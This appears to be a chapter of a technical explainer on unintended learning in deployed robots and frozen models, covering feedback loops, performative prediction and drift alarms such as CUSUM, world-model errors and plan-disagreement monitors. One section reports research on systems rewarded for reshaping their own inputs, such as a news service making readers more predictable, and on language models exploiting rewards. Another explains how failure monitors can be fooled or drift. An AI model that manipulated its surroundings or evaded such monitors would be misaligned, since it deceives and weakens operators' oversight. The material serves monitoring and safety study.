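Unintended learning has to come from a system's experience. If "experience" means what a system has observed and done, a test for learning has to compare systems that have run for the same length of time, and the Patriot shows no learning on that test. The Dhahran battery missed a Scud that a newly started battery would have tracked, but its clock error depended only on how long it had been running. Two batteries started at the same moment would have had the same error, even if one had tracked fifty missiles and the other none.

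Spirit counts as a case of learning because a rover that had created fewer files over the same number of days would have answered the same commands normally. This use of "learning" is broader than the everyday one, since the leftover file entries contained no useful information about Mars, but the change is the same kind as when a text-based agent gets worse as its memory fills up.

The X-15 controller's gain also depended on what had happened in flight, so in this sense the controller learned whenever it adjusted the gain. Its designers wanted it to adapt to thinner air, but electrical noise also lowered the gain and an overloaded signal raised it. Those changes were unintended learning, even though engineers had written and approved the rule that produced them.

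For maps and calibration, the answer depends on whether the robot changed the stored values itself.

| Change in the mobile robot | Unintended learning? |
|---|---|
| Tyres wear while the stored circumference stays the same | No, the hardware changed |
| Someone moves the shelves and the map stays the same | No, the building changed |
| The robot lowers the circumference after a week on a wet floor | Yes |
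| The robot saves a wall in the wrong place | Yes |
| The robot keeps avoiding an aisle after the pallet has gone | Yes, if its own updates marked the aisle as blocked |

Several of these rows may share a symptom, such as a robot that stops 20 centimetres from its charging dock. Comparing the stored wheel circumference with the factory value shows whether the robot has changed it, and measuring the tyre shows whether the change was correct.

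## Traces left in the surroundings

A delivery robot with fixed weights and no memory might cross a gravel yard every day, steering towards anything in the camera image that looks like a track. On the first day it takes a roughly random line. Its wheels leave faint marks, which it tends to follow the next day, and after a month it drives along a rut. Resetting the robot would not change its route, because the only record of its past crossings is in the gravel.

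Even a policy that uses only the present observation can therefore be affected by its own past actions. This feedback loop is not unintended learning, because the robot would cross a freshly raked yard just as it did on the first day.

### Earlier work as a trace

A robot that stacks boxes builds on its own earlier work, so a crooked first layer makes every later layer harder to place. Coding agents, which are language models that write programs, face a similar problem. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models built programs in steps. At each step, the agent received a new requirement and its code from the previous step, but not the conversation that had produced the code. Because the weights were fixed, earlier steps could affect later ones only through the files.

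The researchers measured how much of each program's complexity lay in functions (named blocks of code) that were already complicated. This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects. The average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Agents passed the basic tests at 64.6% of first steps but only 35.5% of last steps. Later requirements may be harder, so the old code may not explain the whole decline. Giving an agent clean code at a late step would show how much the old code contributes. Telling agents to avoid bloated code made their programs cleaner at the start, but the programs generally deteriorated just as fast.

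A model can also encounter its own past answers on web pages. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with models that answer questions by reading a set of pages. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times. In most versions, it then expanded one answer into an article, which was added to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. This did not happen when the researchers left out the self-written articles.

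One question asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in only two of the ten answers. After five rounds, every name appeared in all ten or in none. Different names remained when the researchers repeated the simulation, so the outcome seems to have depended on chance.

A single self-written article was often enough to make a model's answers more alike. In one comparison, all ten answers initially listed the same items for 3% of the questions that asked for a list. This rose to 22.8% after one self-written article replaced an original page, and to 28.7% when such articles replaced every page. The models also cited their own articles more often than their share of the pages would predict. New pages by other writers would probably slow the effect, but the simulations added none.

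A robot that reads its own log is a borderline case. If the log is on the robot's computer, it is stored state, and any change it causes in the robot's responses counts as learning. If the robot posts reports to a building's shared incident system and later reads them there, the same words are part of its surroundings. They can mislead the robot equally in both places, but resetting it removes only the copy on its computer. Language models make mistakes of this kind. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of models, including GPT-5.2, carrying errors over from their earlier replies in the same conversation. The models avoided these errors when the researchers left the earlier replies out.

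### People who work around the machine

Suppose a warehouse robot stops whenever someone steps in front of it. Each week, a fifth of the workers who still do this learn to wait instead. After n weeks, the share who wait is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% after one week and 67% after five. The robot itself has not changed, but it stops less often and delivers faster, so from its log it seems to have become better at moving among people. If the warehouse then hires temporary staff who have not learned to wait, the robot seems to get worse again.

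A fault can also go unnoticed because the people it affects stop using the system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers, who may then stop using them. The remaining recordings come mostly from people the system understands. The paper calls this a sampling loop because it changes who uses the system. Other loops change the users themselves, or only the system's measurements of them. All of these loops can occur with a frozen model. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a sampling loop mathematically, with each group's share of the users depending on how accurately the system serves that group.

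Accuracy can be misleading when people act on a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, and doctors give extra care that keeps the patient well, the model appears to have been wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient's death makes the model appear to have been right. Patients may also learn to exaggerate their symptoms if they know that a high-risk score brings more care.

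### When surroundings settle or run away

Let D(t) be the distribution of inputs at time t, meaning how often the system encounters each kind of observation. If the policy π is fixed and D(t) captures everything relevant about the surroundings, then:

D(t+1) = T(D(t), π)

T describes how the surroundings respond to the policy. The inputs, and with them the system's behaviour, can keep changing although π does not.

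This equation comes from the study of *performative prediction*, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation app that sends many drivers down the same quick road and jams it. In the original theory, the surroundings respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed, so a frozen model would change its inputs only once. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response also depend on the current state of the surroundings, so the inputs can keep shifting.

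Suppose each day's crossings of the gravel yard deepen the rut by 2 mm, plus 30% of its depth the day before, because a deeper rut attracts more crossings. If a groundskeeper rakes the yard every evening, 20% of the depth remains the next morning, compared with 90% without raking.

With raking: depth = 2 + 0.5 × previous depth

Without raking: depth = 2 + 1.2 × previous depth

| Day | Rut with raking (mm) | Rut without raking (mm) |
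|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 51.9 |

The raked rut settles at 4 mm, where raking removes as much as the day's traffic adds. The other rut deepens at an increasing rate, though in practice something would stop it, such as hard ground under the gravel or a stuck robot. Pagan and colleagues note that limits like these can stabilise a self-reinforcing loop. The robot is identical in both yards, so an engineer who inspected only the robot would not learn why its route had become so rigid.

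Raking also gradually removes the effect of the ruts' starting depth. If the ruts in two raked yards initially differ in depth by 8 mm, the difference halves every day and is below 0.01 mm after ten days. Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each round under a fixed policy shrinks the difference between any two input distributions to at most ε times its previous size, for some ε below 1, the inputs approach the same final distribution from every starting point.

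If ε is 1 or more, this guarantee no longer holds. The inputs may keep changing in the same direction, as in the unraked yard, or swing back and forth. Suppose a fixed program counts the robots that used each of two corridors in the previous hour, then sends that many down the other corridor. If eight robots use corridor A and two use B, then two use A and eight use B in the next hour, and the numbers swap every hour after that. The surroundings can also settle into different final states, as in Druck and Smith's repeated simulations, which ended with different names.

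Freezing a model can prevent a runaway loop. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a classifier predicts that an outcome will be θ, and the real outcome d responds to the prediction:

next d = 1 + ε × d + ε × θ

Let ε be 0.6, and let the outcome d and the classifier's prediction θ both start at 1. If θ stays at 1, d rises to 2.2, 2.9 and 3.4, and settles at 4. If engineers retrain the classifier every round to predict the latest outcome, d rises to 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.4 and never settles. The frozen classifier is stable but inaccurate, since it still predicts 1 when the outcome is 4.

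*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems that retrain on data containing their own predictions. It gives conditions under which the errors shrink towards zero and others under which the errors spread without limit. Shrinking errors can be misleading, because such a system is partly predicting its own earlier output.

This theory is hard to apply to a real site because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, there is no clear way to check whether the surroundings follow a fixed rule or how sensitive they are. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the rule by letting the data depend on every model deployed so far, as when years of recommendations shape a listener's taste in music.

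### A visible path as memory

The rut serves partly as a memory, because it shows where the robot has driven before. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded corner, she must have seen the page unfolded before.

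Martin and colleagues prove that artifacts shorten the history an agent has to represent. If a history of m observations contains an artifact, there is a history of m − 1 observations that gives exactly as much information about the next observation. Roughly, the agent can drop an earlier observation because the artifact already implies it. The artifact must imply it with certainty, so wheel tracks that another vehicle might have made would not qualify. They leave such partial evidence for future work.

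They then tested simulated agents on a 13-by-13 grid. Each agent saw only the area around it, chose each move from its current observation alone, and earned a reward for reaching a goal. The researchers measured an agent's capacity by its number of weights. They compared agents of various sizes with and without a visible path, using 30 runs for each.

With the shortest path visible, a simple agent with 16 weights for each possible move earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The larger agent was easy to beat, because agents of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path. The smaller agents also received a smaller part of the image, so the agents differed in view as well as capacity. Even with only a random path or a set of landmarks, an agent with 256 weights outperformed one with 400 in an empty grid. The agents were therefore doing more than following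 a line to the goal, and may have used the marks to tell places apart.

In one experiment, which resembles the gravel yard more closely, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. Its reward rose at nearly every agent size, but the saving in capacity was statistically significant only for the agent with 256 weights, so the evidence is weaker than for the fixed paths.

All these agents were still training, so their weights changed as they moved. The experiments show that an agent's surroundings can serve as memory, but they do not measure how the behaviour of a system with fixed weights drifts. To measure that, researchers could freeze a trained agent's weights, let it leave a trail, and compare its routes before and after they erased the trail.

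Ants use their surroundings in a similar way when they follow pheromone trails to food. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a term that Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building.

### Causing a shift and being rewarded for it

Nobody trained the gravel robot to make a rut, but training can reward a system for changing its surroundings, even if its designers did not intend this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls a change in a system's inputs *auto-induced distributional shift* if the system's own behaviour causes it. The paper's main example is a news service that earns a higher score when it predicts readers' clicks correctly. The service can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

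A system has an incentive to cause a shift whenever the shift would raise its score. However, it may never learn to act on that incentive if its training method gives no credit for later benefits. Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" to find out which training methods lead a system to act on it.

In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but it removes the next round's error on the first number, which on average equals that number's variance. If the variance is greater than 0.25, guessing this way lowers the total error over time, and a system that learns to do it fails the test.

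The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is acting on the hidden incentive.

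Systems with ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but many failed when the researchers added *population-based training*. This method runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still adjusted to immediate results, but selection favoured those that had made their own next rounds easier.

Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it often cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. This made cooperating look better than it was.

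Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in the unit tests but not in a simulated news service. The simulation was designed so that readers' interests shifted, and population-based training made them shift faster and further.

A frozen system can acquire such a habit only in training. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of the warehouse robot for a month each and keeps the one that stops least often. One version drives uncomfortably close to people, who learn to stay away, so it stops less often. The company may then choose an intimidating robot without intending to, much as population-based training selected learners that cooperated.

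After a month, the intimidating robot and a harmless one might both have clear aisles, so the aisles alone would not show which robot was rewarded in training for clearing them. Their first days at a new site would reveal more, because the intimidating robot should stop more often than the harmless one until people learn to avoid it. In the unit tests, systems that acted on the incentive likewise accepted worse results at first in return for easier conditions later. Rewarding a robot for changing its surroundings is not a fault in itself, since a robot that clears tables has to change what it will see next.

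In the clearest of the later experiments described here, by Orlanski and colleagues and by Druck and Smith, models with fixed weights shifted towards cluttered code or identical answers, although nobody rewarded them for it. None of these experiments followed a robot in service.

Retraining could reinforce a shift in behaviour that was not originally rewarded. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) introduces 72 simulated social environments for studying how language models exploit institutional rewards. It warns that training later models on the results of deployment could reinforce such behaviour. A robot maker could cause the same problem by training its next model on service records. If robots that people avoid score better in those records, the next version may learn to drive even closer to people.

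## Alarms on results and sensor data

Operators often find out that a robot's behaviour has changed before they know why. A rise in failures is the most obvious sign, but it takes many runs to confirm. Monitoring sensor readings and the policy's plans can reveal a problem within seconds, but it also produces more false alarms.

### Counting failures

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 50 deliveries a day and normally fails at 2% of them, and its operator wants to know if that rate rises to 5%. One bad day is weak evidence of a rise, because a robot with a 2% failure rate still fails three or more times on about one day in 13. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) adds up the evidence over many days. According to *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025), Page proposed the method in 1954, and Moustakides showed in 1986 that it is optimal when both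 rates are known.

The operator keeps a score S, which starts at 0, and updates it after every delivery:

after a failure: S ← S + 0.916

after a success: S ← S − 0.031, but never below 0

Each step measures how much better a failure rate of 5% fits the result than a rate of 2% does. A failure is 2.5 times as likely at 5%, so the step is the natural logarithm of 2.5, which is 0.916. A success is slightly less likely at 5%, so the step is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.98, which is −0.031.

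At a failure rate of 2%, there are about 49 successes between failures, enough to cancel the 0.916 that each failure adds to S, so S keeps returning to zero. At 5%, there are only about 19 successes between failures. These remove only 0.59, so S climbs.

The operator raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold of 9.21. A CUSUM with threshold h runs for at least eʰ observations on average before a false alarm, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). At 9.21, that minimum average is about 10,000 deliveries, or 200 days.

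Once the failure rate is 5%, S rises by an average of 0.01628 per delivery (before rounding the steps). Dividing the threshold, 9.21, by this average gives a delay of about 566 deliveries, or 11 days. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to false statements by language models, explains why this division gives the delay. The threshold is the amount of evidence needed to raise the alarm, and each observation supplies a little of it. When false alarms must be extremely rare, no method can be much faster.

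Both figures are conservative in this example. A more precise calculation for these two rates gives an average of about a million deliveries between false alarms. An operator who would accept one false alarm in 10,000 deliveries could lower the threshold to about 4.6 and detect the rise in roughly 240 deliveries, or five days.

The delay also depends on how large the change is. The table keeps the same steps and the threshold of 9.21.

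| New failure rate | Average change in S per delivery | Deliveries before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.003 | No steady rise |
| 5% | 0.016 | 566 |
| 10% | 0.064 | 145 |
| 20% | 0.158 | 58 |

This alarm would probably take a very long time to detect a rise to 3%. Steps designed for 3% would still take about 4,200 deliveries, or 83 days.

The operator may not know the normal rate exactly. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the shortest possible delay then depends on the normal rate that is hardest to tell apart from the new one. If any rate up to 3% counts as normal, a new rate of 5% has to be distinguished from 3% instead of 2%, and the same simple formula gives a delay of about 1,600 deliveries.

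Mistakes in recording the outcomes delay detection even more. The automatic critic that Zhao and colleagues used to judge robot arms rejected about 32% of real successes and passed roughly 36% of failures. With that critic, a true failure rate of 2% would be recorded as 32.8%, and 5% as 33.8%. Telling the two rates apart at the same threshold would take about 45,000 deliveries, or nearly two and a half years.

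### Why repeated significance tests mislead

An operator might instead run a significance test every week and raise an alarm whenever the week's failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the normal rate. Each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm after n weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 weeks and 93% after a year.

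Pooling all the data since installation makes the tests overlap, so false alarms build up more slowly, but it also lets old successes mask recent failures. Suppose the robot has made 10,000 deliveries with 200 failures, and then another 566 at the higher rate with 28 failures. Its overall failure rate is 2.16%, which is well within the range that chance could produce at the original 2%. A CUSUM would, on average, reach its threshold of 9.21 at about this point, because S never goes below zero and so a long good record cannot offset later failures.

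### Comparing predictions with sensor readings

A delivery robot's sensors may report 20 times a second, while each delivery produces only one outcome. A *world model* is a network that predicts a robot's next sensor readings from its recent readings and actions. If the predictions suddenly get worse, the robot or its surroundings may have changed. This check doesn't require anyone to label runs as successes or failures.

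Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, predicted sensor values for the next 15 steps and averaged the errors across all steps and values. They did the same for the reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing its task. They raised an alarm when either error moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average. Their robots then resumed training, but a robot with fixed weights could use the same alarm.

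Domberg and Schildbach tested an alarm based on prediction error on three machines. In a simulated two-legged walker, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint. In a simulated four-legged robot, they cut the speed of one hind leg's motors to a third. They also moved a policy from simulation to a real model car, one tenth the size of a racing car, and the prediction error rose immediately. They describe all three detections as quick but give neither exact delays nor a false-alarm rate.

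A limit of three standard deviations can still produce frequent false alarms. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them would exceed the limit by chance. At 20 readings a second, that is a false alarm about every 19 seconds. Real errors are neither independent nor exactly normal, so an operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on the actual robot.

Averaging can also hide a change. When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip, the car's reward fell by about 20% and it sometimes spun in corners. The error in predicting its rate of turn had a clear peak, but the average error across all the sensor values barely changed.

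Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, combined prediction errors with an estimate of the machine's physical properties, such as the strength of each motor. They recorded 240 runs of a real model crane with five human operators. In 80 runs nothing went wrong, in 40 something struck the load or its cable, and in the other 120 the researchers slowed one of the three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. A normal run counted as correct only if no alarm occurred, and a faulty run only if an alarm occurred during the fault.

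The researchers scored each method by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Random alarms scored 0.17. With accurate motion tracking, a method that detected unusual individual readings scored 0.29, and a physics simulation that predicted the crane's movement scored 0.77. With only ordinary cameras, the method based on individual readings fell to 0.16, no better than chance. Beddow and colleagues' system scored 3% higher than the best alternative with motion tracking and 26% higher with cameras. It also correctly identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases, which few alarms of this kind can do.

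Engineers can watch for known faults more directly. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a four-legged Spot robot that reads gauges and has a detector that separates known failures, such as systematic misreadings, from unfamiliar problems, so the robot can respond differently to each. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory soldering robot with separate checks for eight problems, including a feeder that stops supplying solder. The engineers added these checks after the robot had worked on 108 motors, so the checks' detection rates come from later stress tests.

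### Modelling a robot's routine

When a robot repeats the same job, engineers can also compare each run with earlier ones. *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots* (Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues, 2020) uses a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a routine as a few modes and the chances of moving between them. Each mode has a typical range of sensor readings. For a boat that surveys a lake in straight lines, the fitted model had three modes, which correspond to travelling up, down and right on the map.

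The method takes the latest window of readings, finds the mode that fits most of them, and compares the readings with what is normal for that mode. The comparison uses the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For a single sensor whose readings have the same spread σ in both cases, the squared distance is:

H² = 1 − exp(−(difference in means)² / (8σ²))

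If a boat normally travels at 1.0 metre per second with a spread of 0.1, a window averaging 1.1 gives H² = 0.12, and one averaging 1.3 gives 0.68. Because H² cannot exceed 1, setting a threshold is easier than with a measure that has no upper limit.

Azzalini and colleagues tested the method on a water-monitoring boat that followed a set path on Lake Garda once a day for 11 days. They trained the model on data from the first day. An expert judged days 2 to 10 normal and day 11 anomalous. With a 50-second window, the method flagged stretches of day 11 when the boat was off course or moving too fast, including one where its path looked normal. The area under the curve plotting detections against false alarms was 6% larger than for a standard method, but all the anomalies came from a single day.

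They also compared whole runs after they had finished, which delays detection at least until the run ends. The distance from day 1 was 0.011 for day 2 and 0.242 for day 11. They then applied this whole-run comparison to a robot that looked for an elderly person in a test house and delivered reminders. An expert had labelled four of the 149 runs as anomalous, and all four stood out from the rest. Detecting all four is encouraging, but consistent with a true detection rate as low as 40%.

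Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022), in *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0*, used a time window of about three seconds on a wheeled factory robot. They trained the model on two normal trips of 32 seconds each and tested it on one trip that went wrong. Every moment it flagged was anomalous, and it flagged 88% of the anomalous moments. The laser readings became unusual about four seconds before the robot's position did. The operators thought the cause was probably a building window that was curtained during the normal trips but uncovered during the test.

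### Disagreement between successive plans

Many robot policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each new plan partly covers the same period as the old one. In normal operation the two plans should roughly agree where they overlap. If one plan goes left around a box and the next goes right, the robot may hit the box.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an alarm and made it part of a monitor called Sentinel. A policy may choose at random between two equally good routes, so comparing single plans would be misleading. Sentinel therefore samples many plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so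 that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below it.

A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends video of the run to a vision-language model, which checks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, but a robot that is merely stuck can usually wait that long.

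In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the comparison of plans caught 99% of erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. On average, the alarm came 7.2 seconds into a run with familiar boxes and 14.7 seconds with unfamiliar ones. In two simulated tasks, the comparison caught only 44% of failures with a consistent plan. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

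The researchers also tested a real robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plans | 8 | 1 | 9.8 seconds |
| Video check | 9 | 0 | 12.9 seconds |
| Either of the two | 10 | 1 | 9.6 seconds |

These times are measured from the start of the run, so they do not show how long after the first mistake the alarm came. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them, and is not guaranteed to catch them. An operator could track drift over weeks by applying a CUSUM to the number of runs that set off the alarm.

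### Alarms that mostly measure time

Some of these detection rates may make the alarms look better than they are. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failing run continues until time runs out. A timer that goes off after a fixed number of steps will therefore catch most failures without using any sensor.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images and uncertainty about the next action. It scored both on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. The clock equalled or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On one, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712.

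The researchers then ran 816 new simulated episodes with a frozen policy. Changing only the rule for when an episode ends raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965. In a separate test of 1,248 episodes, adding camera data to a monitor that used the robot's state and movements raised its chance of ranking a failing run above a successful one by only 0.35 percentage points.

Sentinel's running total can only grow as a run gets longer, so run length may explain part of its success too. In one pair of its real chair-pushing runs, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48, so an alarm set to go off at step 24 would have separated them. A fairer comparison uses only runs still going at a given step, which have all lasted equally long. Li and colleagues found that FIPER was then better than chance a quarter of the way through two of the tasks, but at none of the points they checked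 in the block-pushing task. They also found that a score that penalises late alarms never significantly favoured the clock.

### When the monitor itself drifts

A trained monitor can go out of date in the same way as a trained policy. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, studied monitors that use a VLA's internal activations to estimate the risk that the current run will fail. They measured how often a failing run received a higher peak risk than a successful run of the same task, with a score of 0.5 being chance. So that monitors could not score well just by tracking elapsed time, they cut every run to the length of the task's shortest run.

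Their own monitor learns from each run's outcome, while the policy it watches stays fixed. Only the last layer of the monitor's network changes, with a pull towards its original values so that a few unusual runs cannot move it far. The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, with unannounced switches to a different task or policy version.

| Runs scored | Frozen monitor | Self-updating monitor |
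|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1 to 10 after the switch | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 21 to 30 after the switch | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| All runs after the switch | 0.536 | 0.656 |

The new monitor did worse than the frozen one while nothing had changed, and it needed at least ten outcomes after the switch before it did better. Its score of 0.656 is still modest, since it puts about one pair in three in the wrong order. In simulation, where the drifts included dim light, moved cameras and worn fingers, it beat the frozen monitor by 0.021 to 0.050 on four of five test sets.

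The alarm threshold τ adjusts as well, but only after successful runs, because only those can produce a false alarm:

after a false alarm: τ ← τ + 0.045

after a success without an alarm: τ ← τ − 0.005

One false alarm offsets nine successes without an alarm, so the false-alarm rate settles near 10%. In the simulated tests, the rate was 8.2% to 8.9% overall, but 19% to 37% when the light and the objects changed together. There were too few recorded real runs to set a 10% threshold, so they provide no false-alarm rate.

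In 48% of failing runs on the main simulated test set, the monitor raised an alarm in less time than the task's shortest successful run took. The frozen monitor did so in 39%. An alarm this early may still come too late to prevent the failure.

A poor update rule can make a monitor miss most failures. When Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold move after every run, including failures, correct alarms made the monitor less sensitive. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the share of failing runs with an alarm fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. Retraining the monitor whenever a separate test detected drift did not help either, and on every simulated set it did worse than leaving the monitor frozen. On the set used for development, the test typically detected drift 17 runs late.

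Self-updating monitors also depend on correct outcomes. Reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered the score on the real runs by 0.036, and withholding half of them lowered it by 0.060. These errors were random. If a success detector instead always passes test tubes that rest on the edge of a rack, the monitor will presumably learn that this is safe, and the failures will be neither recorded nor flagged. That would be unintended learning in the monitor, even if the policy is frozen. An operator could run a frozen copy of the monitor as a reference, which takes about one millisecond per decision on the small computer used in the tests. If the two monitors increasingly disagree about similar runs, the self-updating one has changed.

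### False alarms and changes that raise none

Unusual inputs do not always cause failure. In the box-closing test, Agia and colleagues tried three alarms that measured how much camera images or other observations differed from familiar ones. All three flagged every successful run with unfamiliar boxes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that a change in background colour may set off its alarm on a real two-armed robot. In Azzalini and colleagues' test house, two of the four anomalies occurred because the robot sensibly changed its route when the person was in an unexpected place.

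Slow changes cause the opposite problem if the alarm keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a prediction error grows by a thousandth of a standard deviation with each reading, and the alarm compares it with the average of the last 1,000 readings. That average trails the current error by only half a standard deviation, so the difference rarely crosses a limit of three standard deviations. After 10,000 readings the error has grown by ten standard deviations, and the baseline has grown with it. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports a related weakness in groups of small robots, where a CUSUM can get worse as its reference absorbs readings from after the change. A reference fixed on the day of installation avoids this, but it will raise alarms about harmless changes such as the seasons.

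An alarm on outcomes cannot detect learning that leaves the success rate the same. The gripper that squeezes harder after every slip may deliver as many objects as before, until it picks up a wine glass and breaks it. The hospital robot that avoids lift B completes all its deliveries in lift A. In both cases S stays close to zero. A CUSUM of grip force or of trips in lift A would rise, but only if someone had decided in advance to record them.

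## Telling learning from a changed world

If a warehouse robot starts taking longer routes, it may have learned something, or someone may have moved the shelves. To tell which, the operator can keep the environment the same and change only the robot's state. In a *reset test*, the operator clears the state or restores an earlier copy, then checks whether the earlier behaviour returns. In a *memory swap*, the operator runs the same frozen policy with two different memories in the same situation and compares its actions.

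Both tests follow from the definition of learning as a changed response to the same situation. They compare the present state with an earlier one, so preparation starts on the day the robot arrives.

### Saving the state at delivery

The operator first copies everything the robot can change in service, such as maps, calibration values, counters and notes. A *fingerprint* of each file makes later comparisons quick. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different result. The fingerprints of the weights and program should never change. If they do, the system is not frozen, and the operator should first look for an update or a fault.

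Most state files will have new fingerprints within days, because the robot writes to them as it works. A new fingerprint does not show how large the change was. The gripper's file would get one whether m had risen to 0.001 or to 0.672. The operator also needs dated copies to find out which values changed and when. A stored wheel circumference that fell from 500 to 490 millimetres during a wet week is an obvious possible cause of a change in behaviour, but a change in thousands of network activations is much harder to interpret.

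*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) applies fingerprints to a robot's record of the objects around it. Each entry describes one change, such as a jar going into a cabinet, and has a fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Li tested this on 103 recorded runs of a simulated humanoid robot. Replaying the entries in order reproduced the final state exactly in every run, and the checks caught all 412 entries that Li deliberately corrupted. An engineer could use such a log to rebuild the robot's record as it stood the day before its behaviour changed.

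Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also calculate a new chain, so the operator has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else. Li's prototype is also too slow for a busy robot because it rechecks the entire log before adding each entry. It took 52 seconds to write 500 entries.

### Repeating a reference task

Comparing files does not show whether the robot acts differently, so the operator can have it repeat the same task under the same conditions, at delivery and then at regular intervals.

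A fixed movement that involves no trained policy can be used to check the robot's body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programmed an arm to visit a set of positions at different temperatures, loads and speeds, while a separate instrument measured the tool's actual position. If the gap between the intended and measured positions grows, the cause is probably the arm or its calibration. Qiao and Weiss developed a quick version of this check at NIST for precise jobs such as welding and drilling.

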